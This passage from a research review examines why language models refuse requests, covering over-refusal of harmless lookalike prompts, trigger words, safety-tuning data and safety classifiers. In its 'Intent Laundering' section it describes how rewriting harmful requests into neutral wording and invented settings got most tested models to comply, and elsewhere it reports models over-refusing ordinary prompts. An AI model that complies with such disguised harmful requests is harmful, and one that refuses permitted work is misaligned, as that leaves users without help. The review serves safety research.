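| Safety examples | Statements only | Full refusals | Rationales only |
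|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

All four models answered fewer lookalikes after training on 2,048 statements than on 256, and Llama's decline was the largest. The extra statements could do little to reduce harmful answers, since the models trained on 256 already answered at most 5% of AdvBench prompts. Some of the decline may come from the balance of the data, because the ordinary examples stayed at 1,024 while safety examples grew from a fifth of the training set to two thirds. But the balance changed in the same way for rationales, and Llama's rate hardly changed with those, although Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 65% to 54%.

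Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version of the same Llama base model, answered 85% of XSTest lookalikes, against 39% for Kim and Kim's full-refusal version. It was slightly less safe, answering 7% of AdvBench prompts and 4% of MaliciousInstruct prompts. The full-refusal version's low score on the lookalikes therefore can't be due to a limit of the 8-billion-parameter base model. The cause of the difference is unclear, because Meta used a much longer tuning process and has not published its data. That data may have included prompts similar to those in XSTest, which had been public for about a year when Meta released the model. Other companies' released models differ in how often they over-refuse and how often they comply with harmful requests.

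### Harmless content inside harmful requests

A model that learns stock statements also has to connect them with something in the request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training ties refusal to everything in a harmful request, including its harmless parts, which the paper calls refusal triggers. One of its examples is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but the model also learns to refuse requests containing "Can you help me" or "create a video".

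Their account follows from the usual training objective, which combines two losses:

*L* = α·(loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α)·(loss on answering harmless ones).

The second term should teach the model that asking about videos is fine, but it can do this only if the harmless examples include such requests. A general collection like Alpaca may contain few examples that resemble the harmful set.

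To test the idea, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request while keeping the rest. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each result in three versions, each further from the original than the last. The first kept every object and action but changed the wording, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several. The researchers tested these prompts on a Llama 3 8B model that another developer had modified so that it rarely refused, before and after new safety tuning with α = 0.2.

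| Harmless prompt | Refused before tuning | Refused after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| May drop one element | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| May drop several elements | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Rewording the requests made almost no difference as long as the objects and actions stayed the same, which is hard to explain if the model was matching words. It had apparently learned to refuse requests about getting documents out of filing cabinets, however the user phrased them. This requires some understanding of what a request is about, but not of what makes it harmful. It falls between the two hypotheses about safety tuning, that models learn surface cues or that they learn a concept of harm.

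Triggers cannot explain all the over-refusal in these experiments. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the same Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have almost nothing in common with burglary or fraud. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that can miscount borderline responses.

Their remedy supports the idea better. They replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless ones made from the triggers. Refusals of mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%. Harmful compliance on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, still far below the 86% before tuning. When they built the harmless examples from the more distant rewrites instead, refusals of ordinary user prompts rose from 21% to 55% or more. A few counterexamples did more than a large general collection,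 provided that they closely resembled the harmful requests. The experiments on grammar in RoBERTa had a similar result, and models with less pretraining needed more counterexamples. Xue and colleagues didn't test whether this is also true for harm, because they used only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already had some tuning.

Lu and colleagues trace the problem back to the base model. Their analysis starts from an approximation for how training on one prompt, *x*, changes the response to another, *x*′:

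change in P(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*).

*K* measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the model's parameters. If *K* is large, an update that makes the model refuse *x* will also push it towards refusing *x*′. Lu and colleagues found that *K* was high between harmful prompts and lookalikes, and that safety tuning barely changed it. They conclude that base models acquire this similarity in pretraining. However, they estimated *K* from only 25 prompts of each kind, and a model could still represent the difference between two prompts when *K* is high.

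They then added a short stage before safety tuning that trained each base model to separate its activations for 500 harmful prompts from those for the 250 XSTest lookalikes. The later gains on XSTest mean little, since the models had seen those prompts. But Qwen2.5 1.5B also answered more of the lookalikes in OKTest, up from 75% to 86%, while its share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 72% to 81%. Refusing less often overall could not have improved both. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to separate the two kinds of prompt better than ordinary safety tuning suggests, although it may do so partly by learning more surface cues.

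### Teaching small models to reason about safety

Since rationales that name the requested action reduce over-refusal, a model might do better still if it reasoned about each request before answering. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this to models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which their developers had already tuned for instruction-following and safety. A larger model received harmful requests and a written safety policy, and wrote out its reasoning and a final answer for each request. The small models then learned to reproduce the reasoning without seeing the policy.

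This made the small models reason about everything, including simple multiple-choice questions, which is slow on a phone. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second training stage. They found disguised harmful requests that the original small model answered, and trained the model to reason about requests like those. They also trained it to respond to ordinary questions and openly harmful requests without reasoning first. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 prompts that hide their purpose with, for example, fictional scenarios.

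| Model | Before further training | Direct refusals | Reasoning about everything | Selective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The smaller Qwen model was nearly 5 points worse than the larger one after training on direct refusals. The gap was half a point with reasoning about everything and 1.5 points with selective reasoning. Some of the small model's weakness after training on direct refusals therefore came from the training method. But two sizes are too few to show a trend, and the smaller Qwen model was slightly safer than the larger one after every method on another benchmark, which contains harmful requests from real users.

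Capacity did seem to limit which teachers the small models could learn from. Shi and colleagues tried reasoning models of several sizes as teachers. The larger ones taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model less well, probably because their reasoning was too complex for it to imitate. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak, since it reasoned less well and sometimes gave harmful answers itself. They chose one with 14 billion parameters.

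Shi and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so their results don't show whether the small models became better judges of harm or just more suspicious. The second is a real possibility, because their first-stage prompts came from STAR-41K, and a related dataset has been linked to over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4% after training on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples from the same project. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ten harmful examples were enough to make reasoning models much safer, but the models then over-refused and kept repeating stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question".

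The choice of examples also matters at larger sizes. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared safety datasets on reasoning models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, over-refusal in models with the same starting point depended on the dataset, and 1,000 well-chosen examples led to less of it than another set of 15,000.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained on a stronger model's safety reasoning could learn the reasoning patterns and still retain unsafe behaviour from their base model.

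## Separating harmful content from alarming words in models below 2 billion parameters

Varying harmful content and alarming words independently can show which of them makes a model refuse. Kwon (2026) did this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* with two released models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B. Kwon preregistered the test by fixing the word list and the labels before looking at any results.

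### Four groups of prompts

The list of trigger words covered eight subjects: violence, weapons and explosives, drugs, hacking, self-harm, extremism, sex, and fraud or theft. It also matched inflected forms, so "hacking" counted as well as "hack". Kwon took all 120 prompts for each group from public collections. The table shows Qwen's results. Its last column is the average score, between 0 and 1, that a linear probe for harm gave to the model's activations.

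| Group | Source | Refused | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | AdvBench prompts with a listed word | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, plain | AdvBench prompts without one | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming | XSTest's safe prompts | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | Alpaca instructions | 8% | 0.035 |

Qwen answered none of the requests in the second group, whereas a model that refused only requests containing a listed word would have answered all of them. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on whether a request is harmful, and that alarming words have a smaller effect, which shows up as over-refusal.

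Qwen refused every harmful prompt, so its results can't show whether a listed word makes it more likely to refuse a harmful request. If such a word doubled the odds of refusal from 1,000:1 to 2,000:1, the refusal rates for two groups of 120 prompts would almost certainly look the same. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with a listed word, 59% of those without one, and 12% of the alarming but harmless prompts.

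Kwon calls the 7-point difference a real but small effect of the words. But with 120 prompts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about ±12 points, so it could be zero or nearly 20 points. AdvBench's many near-duplicates make the true margin wider. The gap between 59% and 12% is much too large to be chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what a rule based on the list would produce.

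### What the comparison within AdvBench can show

Kwon bases the conclusion on the two harmful groups because both come from AdvBench and so share a source and a style. They provide good evidence against the word list as an explanation, but weaker evidence for harm as the explanation, because every prompt in both groups is harmful. Showing that harm makes a difference requires comparing the AdvBench prompts with the harmless ones, which come from a different source, so this design can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of source.

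AdvBench's requests share stock phrases and sentence patterns, and the probes that Wang and colleagues trained learned these instead of harmfulness. A safety-tuned model could have learned the same patterns, or it could have tied refusal to the harmless parts of harmful requests, as the Llama model that Xue and colleagues tuned did. Prompts without listed words can therefore still contain many surface cues. Kwon's probe scores don't settle whether the model detects harm or only these cues, since a probe that responded to AdvBench's phrasing would also give both harmful groups similar scores.

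Some prompts in the plain group also use alarming language. One of Kwon's examples is a request for the best way to "destroy my boss's car", and another concerns insider trading. Neither contains a listed word, but "destroy" isn't neutral, and "insider trading" is the name of a crime. The two groups also contain different requests, so they may differ in subject and seriousness as well as vocabulary, although Kwon describes the comparison as stripping trigger words from harmful prompts.

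### What the harmless prompts can show

Qwen refused harmless prompts with alarming words 51 percentage points more often than harmless prompts without them. Kwon treats this gap as an upper bound on the effect of wording, because the alarming prompts all came from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and the plain ones all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The gap therefore also reflects other differences between the two datasets. If wording caused all of it, the effect would be too large for a model that judged harm without relying on keywords.

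The two "alarming" groups also follow different definitions. Only 54 of XSTest's safe prompts contained a word from the list, too few to fill the group, so Kwon decided before scoring to draw from all the safe prompts. If those were the only such prompts among XSTest's 250 safe ones, a random sample of 120 would include about 26 of them. Most of the group would be "alarming" in some way that the list doesn't capture. For example, XSTest includes questions about the privacy of fictional characters, and Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 fully refused 52% of these while refusing almost nothing else in the safe set. Kwon planned to check the results on the 54 prompts alone but gives no separate figure for them.

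A cleaner test would use harmful and harmless prompts that come from one source and contain the same alarming words. XSTest comes close by pairing safe prompts with unsafe counterparts, although wording still partly distinguishes the two sets. Even the small, older models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained refused the unsafe prompts more often than the safe ones.

Another option is to write the missing prompts. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) masked the words of a harmful request one at a time to find which most affected a model's refusal. They then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words, such as questions about defending a computer system, and used these requests to train models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The same procedure could fill Kwon's third group with prompts that match the first group's vocabulary.

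In Kwon's data, Qwen refused 59% of the alarming harmless prompts, yet the probe gave them an average score of only 0.225. This would fit a model that often refuses these prompts even though its activations distinguish them fairly well from AdvBench's. Kwon had first studied XSTest alone and found that the directions for harm and for refusal were almost unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. After running the four-group test, Kwon withdrew the claim that refusal depends on a separate feature, because the many needless refusals in XSTest had made the two directions look more different than they were. In the four-group data, the refusal direction was closer to the harm direction (0.34) than to the one for alarming words (0.13).

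### Why 5.12 is not an odds ratio

Kwon also summarised each model's results with a logistic regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*_harm·*H* + *b*_word·*W*,

where *p* is the probability of refusal, *H* is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and *W* is 1 for alarming prompts and 0 for plain ones. For Qwen, the estimates were 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for words. One normally reads such a coefficient by taking its exponential, which gives an odds ratio. On that reading, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by about 167.

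The data don't support this number or any other. Qwen refused all 240 harmful prompts, so the observed odds of refusal for them are 240 to 0. Whatever value *b*_harm has, a larger one brings the predicted probability for those prompts closer to 1 and improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. *Bring More Data!*, a paper on this problem, gives the formula for a single factor:

*b* = ln[(*f*₀₀ · *f*₁₁) / (*f*₀₁ · *f*₁₀)],

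where the four *f*s count the prompts with each combination of factor and outcome. Here one of the counts in the denominator, harmful prompts answered, is zero.

Any finite estimate then comes from the fitting method. Some programs stop after a set number of steps, and results on such data can vary considerably between programs, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*. Other methods penalise large coefficients, and one of these, Firth's, always gives finite estimates, according to *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence*.

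A penalty probably explains Kwon's figures. Without one, the two harmless groups alone would determine the coefficient for words:

*b*_word = ln(0.59 / 0.41) − ln(0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 2.8.

Kwon's 2.20 is smaller, as expected if a penalty had shrunk it. Fitting the published refusal rates with a common default penalty, half the sum of the squared coefficients, gives coefficients of about 5.1 for harm and 2.1 for words. With a penalty one tenth as strong, the harm coefficient rises to roughly 7.5, which would raise the supposed odds ratio from 167 to more than 1,500 on the same data.

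The order of the two coefficients still holds, since infinity is more than 2.8, but the ratio between them is meaningless. SmolLM2's coefficients, 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for words, are more reliable because it answered some prompts in both harmful groups. They correspond to odds ratios of about 17 and 1.7. However, the harm coefficient measures the effect of coming from AdvBench as much as the effect of harm.

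### Changing one word in the same prompt

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided the problem of different sources by changing single words within a prompt. They tested eight tuned models, including Qwen3.5 at five sizes from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they scored tens of thousands of words by how far adding each one to a prompt moved the model's activations in a direction linked to refusal. They then took harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and replaced the highest-scoring word in each with a synonym that had no harmful association.

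They did much the same with harmful prompts from OR-Bench and XSTest, but chose the word to replace by deleting words one at a time and finding which deletion changed the activations most. Each model answered every version ten times. The table shows the drop in explicit refusals, in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused at first | Fall, harmless | Fall, harmful (OR-Bench) | Fall, harmful (XSTest) |
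|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92.9% | 27.8 | 11.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.7% | 23.2 | 9.1 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.7% | 28.7 | 7.6 | 24.2 |

Replacing a word whose score was near zero lowered refusals of the harmless prompts by at most 5 points, so at every model size the effect depended on which word was replaced.

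The model size at which it mattered most is less clear. On harmless prompts, the 0.8-billion-parameter model lost 44% of its refusals and the 27-billion-parameter model lost 32%, but the odds of refusal fell by a factor of about 2.2 in the small model and 5.6 in the large one. The ranking depends on the measure because the models started from such different refusal rates. On OR-Bench's harmful prompts, the two smallest models were the most affected, as one would expect if weak models relied more on surface cues. They were the least affected on XSTest's harmful prompts, although those differences are uncertain because there were only 100 prompts.

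Some of the synonyms also changed the request. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the rewriting, judge whether each new prompt still made the same request. Luna accepted only 33% of the harmless rewrites and 58% of the harmful ones, while a second model accepted 53% and 71%. Among the rewrites that Luna accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 19 points on harmless prompts and by 1 to 11 points on harmful ones, depending on the model. Wording therefore does affect refusals, but by less than the table suggests.

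Refusals fell in the small models without a large rise in harmful answers. On the harmful OR-Bench prompts, the share of harmful responses rose by 2.6 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and did not clearly change in the smallest model, where it started at 24%. Some of the lost refusals probably became vague or evasive replies, which were not counted as refusals because the count included only responses in which the model said it could not or would not help.

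A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues deals better with the models' different starting points by using prompts that each model refused about half the time. Half of these prompts were harmful and half harmless, and the researchers added a single word to the end of each. The words ranged from the most alarming on the model's own list, largely sexual terms and slurs, to the most reassuring, such as "poetic" and "whimsical". Refusal differed between the two extremes by 71 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model, 39 in the 2-billion, 53 in the 4-billion, 50 in the 9-billion and 32 in the 27-billion. The smallest model was clearly the most sensitive and the largest the least, but sensitivity didn't fall steadily with size.

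Words that people had chosen as harmful affected the smallest model much less than the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated word from a list of 99, including "bomb" and "hack", to the end of harmful prompts. The refusal rate rose by 10 percentage points at 0.8 billion parameters, 38 at 2 billion and 49 at 27 billion. The smallest model's low starting refusal rate of 10% may partly explain the smaller increase. The model may also have learned fewer of the associations that make such words alarming.

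The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, refused much more often when the inserted word was present. This is hard to attribute to misunderstanding, because the model could evidently tell that the word didn't belong. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model in a separate chat which word someone had inserted by accident, the largest model reliably named it for 127 of 129 prompts, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model for 11 of 130.

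## Removing alarming words while keeping the harmful intent

Replacing one word in a request leaves most of its surface cues in place. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter tried to remove all such cues while keeping the harmful intent. Ten tuned models that had refused nearly all of the original requests answered most of the rewritten ones. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse largely because of these cues. But their rewriting changed more than the wording, so the models may have answered for other reasons.

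### Repetition in the test sets

Golchin and Wetter first looked for repeated phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, a newer collection whose standard version contains 200 harmful requests. The most common included "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft" and "step-by-step instructions". They call such phrases triggering cues. Some, like "steal", sound bad in any context, while others, like "without getting caught", sound bad only in a harmful request. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely incriminate themselves so openly, so a model could do well on these test sets without being safe in practice. They cite earlier security research for this but do not compare the test sets with a sample of real malicious requests.

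They also measured how similar the requests were to one another by converting each one to a vector that represents its content and computing the cosine similarity of every pair. Over 45% of AdvBench requests were near-duplicates, meaning they had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another request. Even at a threshold of 0.99, over 11% had a match. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% of its requests counted as duplicates at 0.85.

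A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so duplicates make a safety score seem to rest on more evidence than it does. Golchin and Wetter therefore kept only one request from each group of AdvBench duplicates for their own tests, which left 207. They also used all 200 requests from HarmBench and 288 from a third collection, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the rewriting.

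### Harmful compliance before and after

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote each request to imply the harmful aim in neutral language and an invented setting. GPT-5.1 also judged the responses. A response to an original request counted as harmful compliance if GPT-5.1 rated it unsafe. A response to a rewritten request also had to be practical in the real world. The standard was stricter for rewritten requests, so the difference in standards can't explain why compliance rose.

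On average, the ten models complied with 3.9% of the original AdvBench requests and 87.5% of the rewritten ones. For HarmBench the average went up from 10.6% to 79.1%, and for StrongREJECT it went up from 3.5% to 88.1%. The table gives each model's rates before and after rewriting, with the small or low-cost models first.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% / 92.3% | 21.5% / 81.0% | 8.7% / 96.5% |
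| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% / 89.4% | 5.0% / 79.5% | 0.3% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% / 95.7% | 0.5% / 83.0% | 0.7% / 94.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.9% / 90.8% | 36.0% / 80.0% | 20.5% / 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% / 91.8% | 14.0% / 80.5% | 1.7% / 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% / 81.2% | 0.5% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 84.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% / 85.0% | 4.5% / 78.5% | 0.7% / 83.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% / 87.0% | 4.0% / 70.5% | 1.4% / 84.0% |
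| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% / 82.6% | 11.0% / 78.5% | 0.3% / 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.7; 4 on StrongREJECT) | 2.4% / 79.7% | 8.5% / 70.5% | 1.0% / 74.0% |

The four small or low-cost models complied with 89% of the rewritten requests on average across the three sets, and the other six with 82%. Weaker models therefore did slightly worse on average, but not in every case. GPT-4o mini complied more often than GPT-4o on two sets but less often on HarmBench. Rewriting also did not consistently raise compliance more in weaker models. On HarmBench, compliance rose by about 60 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and about 89 for GPT-4o, because Qwen had already complied with a fifth of the original requests.

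The increase occurred in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude as well as in a 7-billion-parameter model. If reliance on cues caused it, strong models of the time relied on cues too. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model, because each developer used its own safety tuning.

The strongest models in the study have since been superseded. Experiments later in 2026 tested newer models but changed the prompts less. In November, Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "what steps" and "without getting caught" from 57 harmless OR-Bench prompts. Refusals fell by 4 to 50 percentage points across eight models, including five sizes of Qwen3.5, and the drop was statistically significant in all but Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers acknowledge that deleting a phrase changes the request, but the result supports the idea that at least some of AdvBench's stock phrases trigger refusals in recent models.

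### What else the rewriting changed

Experiments that changed only vocabulary found much smaller effects. In Kwon's comparison, listed alarming words made little or no difference to whether models refused AdvBench prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, single-word replacements that left the harmful request unchanged lowered refusals by at most 11 points. Golchin and Wetter's rewriting raised harmful compliance by 69 to 85 points on average. Part of the difference must come from removing many cues instead of one, but the rewriting's invented setting and unstated aim could account for much of it.

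Golchin and Wetter did not test the change in wording separately from the change in setting. That would have required four versions of each request, combining blunt or neutral wording with a real or invented setting. If neutral wording in a real setting had produced most of the increase, their explanation would be much more convincing. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a word that suggested fiction lowered refusals on Qwen3.5 4B by 3 points, which could be chance. But a single word hardly creates an invented setting, so this is weak evidence that settings don't matter.

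Changing the setting of a harmful request could get it past a model by moving it away from the subjects that the model has learned to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined refusals of people who were trying to defend computer systems. A classifier that used embeddings, which represent a prompt's overall content, predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827, while one that used keywords reached only 0.572, little better than guessing. The paper concludes that models refuse content close to known attacks, including legitimate questions. The Llama model that Xue and colleagues tuned behaved similarly. Such a model could still miss a harmful request set in an invented world, even though it would not rely on a list of forbidden words.

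The models may instead have understood the rewritten requests and judged them less harmful. Many people would see a question about a game differently from the same question about a real town, so it matters how Golchin and Wetter checked that the rewritten requests kept their harmful intent.

They used the responses to check whether the rewritten requests kept their harmful intent. GPT-4o wrote down the harmful aim of each original request. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the response served that aim and how unsafe it was, and separately whether someone could use its details in the real world. GPT-5.1 was supposed to rate the response as safer if the rewriting had lost the original aim. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model gave away something dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model could tell what the user wanted or that a reasonable person would have refused.

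Three human experts rated 100 of the responses. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority on safety in 90% of cases and on practicality in 94%, while pairs of experts agreed with each other in 82% and 77%. High agreement on safety is weak evidence of accuracy if most of the sampled responses were unsafe, as most responses were after rewriting, because a judge that called everything unsafe would also agree with the experts most of the time. GPT-5.1 also produced the rewrites, so it may have been too lenient when judging whether they kept the original intent. But even if a tenth of all responses were wrongly counted as harmful compliance, the corrected averages would still be around 70% to 80%, so errors on that scale can't account for the increase.

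Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers decided they needed better safety data. The company's interest is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the measurements, varying wording and setting separately, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### Recognising the aim and answering anyway

A model that answers a disguised request may have failed to identify the request's aim, or may have identified it and answered anyway. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these cases in 25 models. They wrote four prompts for each of 120 risky aims, varying whether the prompt gave a concrete context and whether it named the type of risk. Each model received every prompt twice, once to state the action, its object and its goal, and once to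 respond. The main comparisons used only pairs of prompts in which the model had identified the aim of both.

Adding concrete context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.8 to 30.8). Unsafe cooperation rose by 10.7 points, although this was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. These models could state the aim when asked, so a failure to understand the request can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because the refusal rate fell by only 6.4 points among the pairs where the model had recovered every detail of the request.

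Naming the risk did not make the models refuse more. The refusal rate fell by an estimated 9.8 points, though the interval included zero, and a second statistical model found a clear fall. A model that relied mainly on alarming words should have refused more often when they were present.

The prompts were much milder than those in AdvBench, which limits the comparison. Wang, Liang and colleagues left out operational detail and phrased the prompts as abstract evaluation requests. For example, a prompt might ask the model to assess whether a request would allow unauthorised access to private data. Answering such a prompt may be reasonable. Automated labels also matched human ones on only 77% of refusal decisions and 76% of decisions about unsafe cooperation.

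A model may also be able to identify a harmful aim when asked, but ignore it when answering the prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) offers a cleaner way to test whether the aim changes the response. Each of its sets has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious prompt about the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. The three main prompts are meant to differ only in their stated purpose, so a change in the response is easier to attribute to intent.

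### Phrases about format

Deleting words unrelated to the harm also changes a request's wording without inventing a setting. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed phrases about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of", from 2,134 harmful requests in seven collections. GPT-4o extracted the core of each request using only words already in it, and a second model checked that the extracted request's meaning followed from the original.

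Of 36 tuned models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the core alone. The effect did not correlate significantly with model size or release date. These results complicate Golchin and Wetter's account, in which expressions like "tutorial" and "in detail" are cues for refusal. Phrases about format seem to make compliance more likely overall, so removing them should have made models refuse more often.

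Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate such phrases with harmless requests. In the OLMo models, whose tuning data is public, the phrases that went with increased compliance were also more common in that data. This would be the reverse of the link Kim and Kim created between alarming words and refusal using stock refusal statements. Some of the effect may arise because the core alone is often a fragment, such as a noun phrase, which may not make clear what the user wants. Xiao and colleagues partly addressed this by adding six styles to 50 harmful requests, and compliance again rose on average with every style.

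### Inconsistent answers to harmless paraphrases

If a model judges requests by their meaning, it should treat paraphrases alike. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested this with about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by writing five variants of each of 2,000 originals. For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had answered and gave each pair a "confusion" score:

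score = 0.4·(token drift) + 0.1·(probability shift) + 0.5·(perplexity gap).

Token drift is the average distance between the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens. The probability shift is the difference in the probability the model assigns to each token, and the perplexity gap is the difference in how poorly the model predicts each prompt as a whole. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score was at least 0.75.

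| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

The confusion rate shows no clear trend with model size. The larger Llama 2 model did slightly worse than the smaller one, but the larger Mistral model, Nemo, had half the confusion rate of the 7-billion-parameter one. The newest small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the lowest rate, while OpenAI's o3, a much more capable reasoning model, had a rate of nearly 30%.

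The measure is questionable. All three parts of the score increase as two prompts become less alike, so a high score could mean that the model had answered nothing very similar to the refused prompt. This is especially likely for Llama 2, which answered only about 40% of the prompts. The answered prompts also didn't have to be paraphrases of the refused one, and even paraphrases needed a cosine similarity of only 0.60 to the original, so their meaning could change. The average scores ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75, so the large differences in the confusion rate depend on where Anonto and colleagues set the threshold. A simpler statistic, the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answered some versions and refused others, would be easier to interpret.

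### Small changes to images

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) found a pattern that looks more like the expected weakness of small models. They tested 18 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, by asking each to describe images of written instructions. In 1,200 of the images, the instruction was harmful. Since the user wanted only a description, the ideal response, which they called safe completion, was to describe the image and warn about its content. They then changed the background, rotated the image, shrank the text or translated it.

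GPT-5-Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, had the highest safe-completion rate at 12.9%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-5-Mini and 2.2% for the full GPT-5. But GPT-5-Nano's rate was the least stable when the images changed. Ren and colleagues infer that smaller models quickly learn superficial patterns of safe completion without learning the underlying principle.

That inference is stronger than the data support. GPT-5's rate could have fallen by at most 2.2 points, so any instability would have been hard to detect. Translation into Chinese also tests language ability as well as safety, because a small model may read Chinese less well. GPT-5-Nano's share of direct answers fell from 86% to 62% when the text was in Chinese, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's share also fell, from 80% to 61%. Refusal rates fluctuated most for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, by more than 25 points, while those of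 the GPT-5 family varied by less than 5 points on average. Ren and colleagues themselves conclude that over-refusal depends on a developer's approach to safety and not on model size.

### Keyword bias in safety classifiers

Some developers of recent products run a separate classifier that can block a prompt before the chat model finishes answering, so a refusal may not come from the chat model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to several models. For Anthropic's Opus 5, an input classifier blocked 794 of them and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 were labelled harmless in their source datasets. The same test found no input-classifier blocks for two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Comparing refusals by Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 would therefore partly measure the effect of the classifier, and rewording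 a prompt might change the classifier's decision but not the model's.

These classifiers can have keyword problems of their own. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, compared six, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They identified the words most closely tied to each label in the training data with the formula

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*)·log[*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)],

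which is large when word *w* is common among prompts with label *y* and makes that label more likely. In the training data of one classifier, WildGuard, the words tied to the safe label were mostly those that form questions, because most of the safe examples were questions and most of the harmful ones were commands.

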